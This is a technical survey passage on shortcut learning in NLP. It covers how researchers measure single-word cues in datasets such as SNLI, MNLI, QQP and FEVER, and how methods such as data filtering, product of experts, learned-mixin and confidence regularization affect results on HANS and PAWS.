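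The same approach did little for paraphrases. QQP contains 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, yet no model trained on it alone exceeded 43% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. PAWS pairs are harder to learn from than HANS pairs. When the researchers trained models on about 12,000 examples of each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

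Training on several datasets at once helped where counterexamples were scarce. Adding inference data to QQP raised BERT's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and slightly improved in-domain accuracy. The gain depended on QQP's own counterexamples. Removing 228 of them from the 364,000 training pairs cut the PAWS score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Results on MNLI were mixed. BERT gained almost six points on HANS but lost 0.8 on MNLI, and the base version of RoBERTa gained nothing.

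### Measuring a cue with the z-statistic

Anyone who wants to repair a dataset first has to find the correlations in it. Gardner and colleagues, who count every link between a single word and a label as spurious, propose a standard statistical test for this. If a word appears $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of those appearances come with a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

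where $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information. With three equally common labels, $p_0 = 1/3$. Suppose a word appears 1,000 times, half of them with "contradiction". The numerator is 0.167, the denominator is 0.0149, and $z$ is about 11. To allow for testing 28,000 words at once, Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, which works out at about 5.

Unlike pointwise mutual information, $z$ grows with the number of times a word occurs. A word that appears 100,000 times with 35% of its uses under one label also has a $z$ of about 11, although its pointwise mutual information with that label is close to zero. In SNLI, the test therefore flags common words such as "for" and "to", which have the highest values for the neutral label, and "there", which has the highest for entailment.

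Such weak cues do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave each label a probability between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this may not show how a model treats the same words inside sentences.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator's habits as a tendency to discard some drafts. Suppose an annotator in a two-label task discards a draft with probability $r$ whenever it combines a certain word with label B. The word then appears with label A in a share $1/(2 - r)$ of cases. If $r$ is 0.2, the share is 56% however large the dataset becomes. More data only strengthens the statistical evidence of this imbalance, with $z$ passing 5 at about 2,000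 occurrences of the word. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if they all respond to the same instructions.

A high $z$ shows that a correlation is unlikely to be an accident, not that it is harmful. For example, Gardner and colleagues examined data for deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The combination of "have" and "of" almost always has the same label in their data, but they don't count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly fixes the answer. This supports Eisenstein's (2022) reply that choosing which correlations to remove takes knowledge of the domain. So does the distinction that Joshi and colleagues (2022) draw between kinds of feature. A director's name and the word "not" could have the same $z$, but a model should ignore only the name. Making "not" equally common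 under every label would remove the easy rule of predicting the label from that word alone, but it wouldn't teach the model how the word affects a sentence's meaning.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) identifies three definitions of "spurious" in use: correlations that exist for no good reason, correlations that fail in new contexts, and all correlations between single words and labels. The choice matters because removing every correlation covered by the last definition would require changes to nearly every common word in a dataset.

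### Editing and filtering

The most direct fix is to add training examples that contradict the shortcut. Tu and colleagues note that adding a small number of HANS or PAWS examples to the training data raises scores on those tests considerably. But researchers have to know the shortcut in advance, and because HANS is built from 30 templates, a model may learn the templates instead of the grammar.

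Counterfactual editing produces more varied examples. People make small changes to existing texts and label the results, for example by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Gardner and colleagues show that these edits can easily preserve the cues. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive, and editors leave the word in place. If every edit reverses the label, 80% of the edited reviews with this word are negative, so the word predicts the opposite label just as strongly. If half the edits reverse the label, the edited reviews with this word are evenly divided between positive and negative. Gardner and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, reversing the label half the time is the only practical way to make the edited data free of single-word cues.

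Two existing sets of edits fit this analysis. In a dataset of yes/no questions, the typical word had a reversal rate of 43%, and almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance. In a dataset of film reviews, every edit had reversed the label, and the cues in the edited reviews were about as strong as those in the originals. This is probably because someone making a review negative replaces "amazing" with a word such as "awful", which is already a cue for negative reviews. The proof assumes that the choice of words to change is unrelated to whether the label changes, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human edits can't satisfy this assumption.

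Adversarial filtering removes examples instead. Researchers train a model on the data, discard the examples it answers easily, and may repeat the process. The remaining data is harder for that model, but not necessarily for later ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race between datasets and models. When SWAG, an adversarially filtered common-sense test, was released in 2018, the best system scored 59%, but BERT soon reached 86%. On HellaSWAG, its more heavily filtered successor, scores started at 47%, and a later model reached 93%.

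Filtering can still remove many cues. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI containing "ambiguous" examples, on which a model's confidence had fluctuated during training. The subset had far fewer significant words, both weak cues and strong ones, than a random sample of the same size. But filtering discards a whole example because of one feature. "Nobody" is so strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI that a strict filter could remove almost every sentence containing it.

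If the biased feature is known, researchers can also balance it directly. Puli and colleagues point out that giving the exceptions more weight does not change the maximum-margin solution, so with enough training a reweighted model may reach the same solution as the original. Dropping majority examples does change the solution, but the smaller dataset makes overfitting more likely. *When More is Less* (2023) reports this trade-off in medical data, where a record's hospital predicted the diagnosis. Balancing the rate of disease between two hospitals often improved results but sometimes failed. Balancing helped more consistently in comparisons that held the amount of data constant.

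### Generating a cleaner dataset

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, avoided losing data by having a language model write replacements. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. Many of its early pairs had the wrong label, so the researchers also trained it to give a hypothesis a low probability when the label before it was wrong. They then removed pairs when a separate inference model had low confidence in the label.

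The next stage, z-filtering, builds a dataset in batches. After each batch, the program recalculates $z$ for a list of features: single words, pairs of adjacent words, hypothesis length, word overlap, and the guess of a hypothesis-only classifier. It then rejects new sentence pairs that contain the features most strongly linked to their label. When Wu and colleagues applied this filter to the generated SNLI-style pairs, it rejected about 85%, because GPT-2 had learned the cues along with the task. They therefore retrained the generator on pairs that passed the filter, while lowering the probability of the words that had caused the rejections.

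They combined the new pairs with the originals in several ways and trained BERT on the resulting datasets. Each MNLI version below that includes generated pairs has about 744,000 examples, nearly twice as many as the original.

| Training data | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
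| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% |

Keeping the original pairs improved all three scores, though some of the in-domain gain may come from having more data. Filtering the original pairs too gave the best result on HANS but lowered the in-domain score by 0.7 points, as one might expect when a predictive cue becomes weaker. The HANS averages are imprecise, with standard deviations between 2.6 and 5.9 points over five runs. Adding product of experts, which changes the training objective, to the version with the original pairs raised its hard-set score to 80.0% and its HANS score to 68.8%.

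The benefit was smaller for stronger models. RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points on HANS but only about a quarter of a point on the hard pairs from familiar genres. ALBERT-xxlarge gained nothing on those pairs.

The method also had less effect on HANS when it started from SNLI, raising RoBERTa-base from 65.3% to 66.9%. Wu and colleagues cite 70.5% for the same model trained on SNLI with TAILOR, a program that edits sentences using a few hand-written strategies, and 59.6% for a larger RoBERTa trained on SNLI after adversarial filtering. These figures come from different experiments, so the ranking is tentative, but they don't suggest that filtering alone is enough.

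### The case against full balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset, while too much leaves nothing to learn. In their first example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can memorise the four phrases. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess the label for "good" by itself.

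Balancing pairs of words too would leave nothing to learn here, because the pairs are the only evidence for the labels, and "not good" would be positive as often as negative. Similarly, for longer texts, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information in the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep the task, and whether a balancing method could find it.

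Even if such a level exists, Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that it would be desirable. Much of what people understand from a text comes from default assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are correlations with exceptions. A model trained on data in which gifts please and disappoint people equally often could not make a reasonable guess when the text doesn't say how the person felt. However, Schwartz and Stanovsky think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

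Instead of balancing, they suggest including more negation, sarcasm and metaphor in training data, relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets, and letting models decline to answer. To illustrate the last point, they gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise".

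The argument is convincing against complete balancing but less so against partial balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some correlations improves generalisation, and Wu and colleagues' results show that balancing a limited list of features can do so with little or no loss of in-domain performance. Tu and colleagues' experiments suggest that equal numbers are unnecessary, since a pretrained model can learn from a few hundred counterexamples if they are varied and easy enough. A balanced fine-tuning set also need not erase a model's default assumptions, because the model can acquire them in pretraining.

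Du and colleagues emphasise a more practical limitation, that changes to the data deal only with biases someone has recognised. Wu and colleagues' filter partly gets around this by including the guesses of a hypothesis-only classifier, which can pick up cues nobody has listed, but only those in the hypothesis.

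## 2019: Training against a known bias

Between July and September 2019, several research groups tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training procedure instead of the dataset. Their methods all require someone to specify the biased feature first, such as cue words in the hypothesis or word overlap between the two sentences.

### Removing the cue from the representation

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tried to make a model's internal representation of the hypothesis useless for guessing the label. They began by imagining a different task. A model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, but it can't predict the premise that way, even with the label as a further clue. If $P$ is the premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $y$ the label, Bayes' rule gives

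$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H)$$

Belinkov and colleagues treat the last term as a constant. This is a rough assumption, since workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise. Training then maximises

$$\log p(y \mid P, H) - \alpha \log p(y \mid H)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the debiasing. The model should predict the label well from both sentences and badly from the hypothesis alone.

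An extra classifier, called the adversary, estimates $p(y \mid H)$, the probability of the label given only the hypothesis. It is attached to the part of the network that encodes the hypothesis and learns to predict the label. Its gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse.

They trained InferSent, a 2017 network that encodes the two sentences separately, on SNLI. The method improved accuracy on 9 of 12 other test sets, though eight of those gains were under two points, and it lowered accuracy on SNLI by 1.1 points on average. On SNLI's hard pairs, where it should have helped most, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%.

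A cue can remain in an encoder's representations even when the adversary fails to detect it. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues froze the finished encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis representations, and this classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, probably because the input word vectors already carry the cues. A follow-up, *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), used several adversaries at once and then 20 new classifiers to look for remaining bias.

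Removing a biased feature completely might not be desirable, since a model needs words such as "not" to do the task. The methods that followed therefore leave the feature in the input and reduce what the model gains by relying on it alone.

### The bias-only model

Three 2019 papers developed this idea at almost the same time: *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang), *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer), and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson).

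Researchers usually first train a bias-only model, which can solve examples only through the biased features. They then train the main model on the same data, using the bias-only model's predictions to change the loss on each example. After training, they discard the bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead train both models at once, but block the bias-only model's gradient from any part of the network that the two share.

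The bias-only model's design determines which shortcut the method counteracts. For cues in the hypothesis, its input is only the hypothesis. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, including whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of it. They made the classifier give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so that it could only distinguish entailed pairs from the rest.

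A good bias-only model does well on the training distribution and badly on examples where the cue predicts the wrong label. A classifier that He and colleagues built from overlap, negation and length features scored 65.4% on MNLI but identified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

### Weighting the examples

The simplest way to act on a known bias is to count some examples more than others. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER without a bias-only model. They gave each training example $i$ a weight of $1 + \alpha_i$, with $\alpha_i$ positive, and chose the values that minimise

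$$\sum_j \max_c s_{jc} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

Here $s_{jc}$ is the weighted share of claims containing phrase $j$ that have label $c$, and the last term discourages large weights. Weighting reduced the share of "did not" claims labelled refuted from 83% to 35%. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs in FEVER-Symmetric and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER.

This calculation covers only phrases in the claim. A bias-only model can represent other kinds of cue, such as overlap, and combine several of them. If $b_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline multiplies the main model's loss by $1 - b_y$. Debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced, adds an exponent:

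$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Clark and colleagues' baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues normally use 2. An example then has a weight of 0.04 if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, and 0.81 if that probability is 10%.

Raising $\gamma$ strengthens the debiasing but lowers in-domain accuracy. With $\gamma$ at 3, BERT reached 72.0% on HANS, compared with 69.3% at the default setting, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the value of 3 using HANS itself, so the 72.0% is an optimistic estimate.

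Weights of this kind ignore how the bias-only model divides its probability among the wrong labels. Clark and colleagues showed the effect of this by adding an artificial token to MNLI hypotheses. The token stood for a label that was correct only 3% of the time, so a model could use it to rule that label out. The bias-only model gave each of the other two labels a probability of about 50%, which made the weights nearly equal for almost every example. On a test set with random tokens, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while training on data with random tokens gave 78.9%. Product of experts, which uses all of the bias-only model's probabilities, reached 77.3%.

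### Product of experts

Product of experts combines the two models' predictions before calculating the loss. Let $p$ be the main model's probabilities and $b$ the bias-only model's. The combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. The loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, and only the main model learns from it.

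Clark and colleagues justify the product by dividing an input $x$ into its biased features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$. For a label $c$,

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) = p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The proportionalities follow from Bayes' rule. The equality assumes conditional independence, meaning that among examples with the same label, the biased features carry no information about the rest of the input. When the labels are equally common, as in MNLI, $p(c)$ is constant and drops out. The bias-only model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$, and training fits the product to the data. The main model can then do best by estimating $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the probability of each label given everything except the biased features.

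Suppose a hypothesis contains "not". The main model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bias-only model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum, 0.45, gives a combined prediction of about 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04.

The gradient on the correct label's logit has size $1 - p_y$ in ordinary training and $1 - \hat{p}_y$ with product of experts. It therefore shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11 if the correct label is contradiction, and grows from 0.70 to 0.93 if it is neutral. The weighting methods multiply the ordinary gradient by the example's weight.

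| Correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (the cue is right) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Neutral (the cue is wrong) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

All three methods give more relative weight to the exceptions, but only product of experts increases the gradient on them. Debiased focal loss has the largest ratio between the two rows because it gives almost no weight to the example that can be solved using the cue.

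Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared their two methods with ordinary training, using BERT. Their bias-only model received only the claim for FEVER and only the hypothesis for SNLI. For HANS, it used overlap and similarity features.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5% | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| FEVER (in-domain) | 86.0% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
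| SNLI, hard pairs | 80.5% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| SNLI (in-domain) | 90.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS | 61.9% | 69.3% | 66.3% |
| MNLI (in-domain) | 84.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Product of experts barely reduced in-domain performance in these experiments, and its gain on FEVER-Symmetric was the largest in the table. That gain may not be typical. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found that the same method raised the FEVER-Symmetric score from 57.9% to 61.7% but lowered the FEVER score by 2.5 points.

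Clark and colleagues report a similar improvement on HANS, from 62.4% to 67.9%, but accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.3 points. Their reweighting baseline did better on both datasets, scoring 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. Results varied widely between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

On HANS, He and colleagues report gains that look much larger, partly because they score the two labels separately. They use F1, which combines the share of non-entailed pairs a model finds with the share of its "not entailed" answers that are right. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, BERT's F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when the bias-only model used overlap features.

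Debiasing may not explain all of that rise. He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for eight passes over the data and the ordinary one for four, and Tu and colleagues later found that longer training by itself improves HANS scores. A version whose bias model saw only the hypothesis, and so could not detect word overlap, did even better on these pairs, with an F1 of 79.8. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that using product of experts against hypothesis cues did not help on HANS, where BERT scored 60.4% with the method and 61.9% after ordinary training.

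### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption behind product of experts can fail when another part of the input indicates whether the cue is reliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case from MNLI. In 80% of training examples, they added a token at the start of the hypothesis that matched the label with 90% probability, and a "0" at the end. In the other 20%, the starting token was random and the token at the end was "1". The bias-only model was given only the starting token, so it was equally confident in both groups.

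When the hypothesis ended in "1", the main model learned to lower its own probability for the label that the token indicated. This offset the bias-only model's misplaced confidence and improved the combined prediction during training. The main model still used this new, reversed shortcut at test time, after the bias-only model was removed, and gave that label an average probability of only 22.5% instead of the 33% expected with a random token.

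Learned-mixin lets the main model decide how much to use the bias-only model for each input:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b)$$

The gate $g(x)$ is a nonnegative learned function of the main model's last hidden layer. A value of 1 gives product of experts, and a value of 0 ignores the bias-only model. In the artificial example, the gate averaged 1.91 when the token was informative and 0.00 when it was random. When the token was random, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5%. Accuracy on the test set with random tokens rose from 71.9% with product of experts to 75.8% with the gate.

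A drawback of the gate is that the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set the gate near zero on every example. This happened on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which each answer is a span of a passage. The bias-only model chose the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The gate averaged only 0.13, and learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences that resemble the question.

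Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty to the loss:

$$R = w\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

Entropy, $H$, is highest when all labels have the same probability, which happens when the gate is closed. With bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 when the gate is 0, 0.64 when it is 1 and 0.16 when it is 2. The penalty therefore pushes the gate open, and the gate's average value on Adversarial SQuAD rose to 5.16.

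With the penalty, the score on Adversarial SQuAD rose from 42.5 to 51.8, compared with 47.2 for product of experts. This score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. On ordinary SQuAD, however, it fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The method also raised accuracy from 39.2% to 52.1% on VQA-CP, a set of questions about images, where the typical answers differ from those in the training data. Product of experts reached only 39.9%.

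These are the best results in the paper, but Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength, $w$, on the test sets, as earlier work had done. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2. Someone facing an unfamiliar test distribution couldn't tune $w$ this way and might get much less benefit. Even with this advantage, the method scored 66.2% on HANS, below both product of experts and simple reweighting.

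### Why solved examples teach the main model little

Product of experts works by shrinking the gradient on examples that the bias-only model already predicts correctly, but this can also lower in-domain accuracy. Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 98% and the main model gives each of the three labels one third. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct label's logit would be 0.67. With product of experts, it is 0.02, because the combined prediction already gives the correct label 98%. The main model therefore learns little from the example, even though the example may contain good evidence as well as the cue.

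He et al. describe the extreme cases of this effect. If the bias-only model is certain of the correct label for an example, the gradient from that example is zero. If it gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. If it is certain of the correct label for every training example, the main model learns nothing, and only new data can help.

The loss should therefore grow with the number of examples that the bias-only model can solve. He and colleagues' results for BERT mostly follow this pattern:

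| What the bias-only model sees | Its accuracy on SNLI | Debiased BERT on SNLI | Its accuracy on MNLI | Debiased BERT on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | n/a | 90.8% | n/a | 84.5% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 89.8% | 52.5% | 84.3% |
| Overlap, negation and length features | 76.7% | 86.5% | 65.4% | 81.7% |
| Both sentences, without word order | 81.2% | 84.7% | 66.1% | 82.1% |

A bias-only model that sees all the words of both sentences uses more than spurious cues, since the words convey much of the meaning. Training a main model against it therefore penalises some of the knowledge that the task requires. Weaker main models lost more accuracy, and one that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3% on MNLI.

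Reducing the gradient is still much better than deleting the examples. When He and colleagues removed every training example that the hypothesis-only model got right, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 65.5%.

An overconfident bias-only model can also cause in-domain errors. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show that the ideal main model under product of experts gives each label a probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)/b_y$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the label's true probability in the training distribution and $b_y$ is the probability the bias-only model gives it. Suppose there are two labels, and contradiction is correct for 90% of a certain kind of input, but the bias-only model gives it 95%. The ratios are 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95 for contradiction and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for the other label. When the main model is used alone, it therefore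 gives the other label a probability of about 68% and is usually wrong. Xiong and colleagues recommend calibrating the bias-only model first, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This improved out-of-domain accuracy in their experiments on inference and fact verification.

Utama and colleagues traced most of one MNLI model's drop in in-domain accuracy to the examples that product of experts had down-weighted. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored BERT's normal accuracy on MNLI but also brought back its poor performance on HANS.

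Down-weighting may waste some useful training data. All these methods assume that the main model would use the shortcut wherever the bias-only model can. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER and found that the biased model failed to predict the main model's behaviour in about a third to a half of examples. The two models often based their decisions on different parts of the input. An ordinary model may therefore already be solving many of the down-weighted examples without the shortcut.

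Clark and colleagues suggested that an ideal method would block the shortcut but still require the model to solve the examples where the shortcut works. They doubted that adjusting the loss from outside could achieve this, and expected it to require finer control over how the model reaches each answer.

Another limitation is that researchers must identify the bias in advance. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues partly addressed this by multiplying the main model's predictions by those of several bias-only models at once. With one bias-only model for hypothesis cues and one for overlap, BERT gained about one point on MNLI's hard pairs and six on HANS, close to the gains from using each bias-only model separately on its own target. But researchers still had to know about both cues. *Learning from others' mistakes* later replaced the hand-designed bias-only model with a weak general-purpose one,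 which learned the cues during training.

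## 2020 to 2021: Lowering confidence, and finding biases nobody has named

The 2019 methods often lowered in-domain accuracy, because the main model learned little from examples that the bias-only model could already solve. They also required someone to name the bias first. Over the next two years, researchers worked on both problems.

### Confidence regularization

In May 2020, Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularization to address the loss of accuracy. The main model still learns from every example, but its training target is less certain when the answer can be guessed from a cue.

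In ordinary training, the target gives the correct label a probability of 1 and the other labels 0. Utama and colleagues build a softer target in three steps. They first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and call it the teacher. They then train a bias-only model and record the probability it gives to the correct label, which becomes the example's bias weight, $\beta$. Finally, they flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_1, \dots, t_K$ by an amount that depends on $\beta$:

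$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

A bias weight of 0 leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. As the weight approaches 1, the target for every label approaches $1/K$.

Suppose every word of a hypothesis appears in the premise, and the teacher gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If overlap features alone give entailment a probability of 0.8, the bias weight is 0.8 and the exponent is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Raising the teacher's probabilities to that power gives about 0.98, 0.60 and 0.46, and dividing by their sum gives targets of about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. With a bias weight of 0.1, the targets would be about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03. The main model trains on these targets with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_j s_j \log p_j$. The method has no extra settings to tune.

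Flattening never changes which label ranks first, so a main model that matched every target would choose the same labels as the teacher on the training set. Product of experts offers less protection against errors on easy examples. For example, the bias-only model might give the correct label a probability of 98%, while the main model gives it 10% and a wrong label 80%. The combined prediction still gives the correct label about 92%, so the gradient on the main model's logit for that label is only 0.08. With confidence regularization and the same teacher, the target for the correct label is 0.35 and the gradient is 0.25, about three times as large.

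The table compares the methods on BERT. The bias-only model used overlap features for the HANS column and only the hypothesis or the claim for the other columns.

| Method | HANS | MNLI, hard pairs | MNLI, in-domain | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.1% | 76.8% | 84.3% | 57.9% | 85.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.9% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 60.4% | 83.1% |
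| Product of experts | 69.2% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 78.3% | 84.6% | 60.5% | 86.4% |

When used against the overlap bias, confidence regularization matched product of experts on HANS and kept BERT's 84.3% accuracy on MNLI, while product of experts lost 1.6 points on MNLI's test set. Almost all of the gain on HANS came from the subsequence pairs, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5%, and the constituent pairs, where it rose from 57.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs rose by less than a point.

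Against hypothesis cues, product of experts gained three points on the hard pairs, compared with one and a half for confidence regularization. Learned-mixin lost the most in-domain accuracy. Utama and colleagues used its default entropy penalty because they had no separate data for tuning it, the situation where Clark and colleagues' results seemed least likely to carry over. Confidence regularization may have lowered in-domain accuracy slightly, since the model debiased against hypothesis cues scored half a point below ordinary BERT on MNLI's official test set.

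Part of the benefit comes from training on the teacher's probabilities, even without the bias weights. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, it scored 64.4% on HANS. When they kept the correct label as the target and used the flattened probability only to weight the example, it scored 65.3%. The full method scored higher than both.

On paraphrases, no method avoided a trade-off. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two labels:

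| Method | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularization lost the least accuracy on QQP but still got four out of five of the misleading PAWS pairs wrong. This was probably because the bias-only model could solve almost 80% of QQP's training pairs from word overlap, and its bias weight was above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets were therefore spread almost evenly across the labels, which left the main model little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data supplied some of the missing counterexamples. Accuracy on the remaining PAWS pairs was then 77.1%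 with confidence regularization and 71.6% with ordinary training.

Confidence regularization also improved calibration. On MNLI, it reduced the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 9.0 points for ordinary BERT to 5.4. The gap was 7.7 points for product of experts and 9.9 for learned-mixin.

A later variant uses no bias-only model. In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023), He, Deng and colleagues treat the teacher's confidence as a sign of a shortcut. When it exceeds a threshold such as 90%, they move part of the correct label's probability to an extra dummy label, so a target of (0, 1, 0) might become (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2). They ignore the dummy label at test time. On FEVER, this raised BERT's in-domain accuracy from 85.6% to 87.5% and its score on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.3%. On MNLI, however, in-domain accuracy fell from 84.5%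 to 81.2%, while the score on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.1%. This is a worse trade-off than with confidence regularization, perhaps because a teacher can also be confident about a pair for good reasons.

### A weak model in place of a named bias

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 also don't require the bias to be specified in advance, but they still use a second, weaker model, which is expected to learn the easiest patterns and little else. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) calls this an implicit bias model, whereas an explicit one receives only predefined features.

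In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) weaken the model by training it on very little data. To see how quickly BERT would learn a planted cue, they first added a number standing for a label to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI. The number matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these, depending on the version of the dataset. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on a test set where the number was always right and close to 0% on one where it was always wrong.

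An early snapshot of BERT could therefore serve as a bias-only model, but its predictions are too uncertain to separate the examples clearly. Training for several passes over a small sample produces a more confident model, which Utama and colleagues call a shallow model. They used 2,000 pairs and three passes for MNLI, and 500 pairs and four passes for QQP. They chose these numbers so that the model got roughly 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right and made over 90% of its predictions with high confidence. They did not use HANS or any other out-of-domain test set to make this choice, so their results are more credible than those of methods tuned on the test set.

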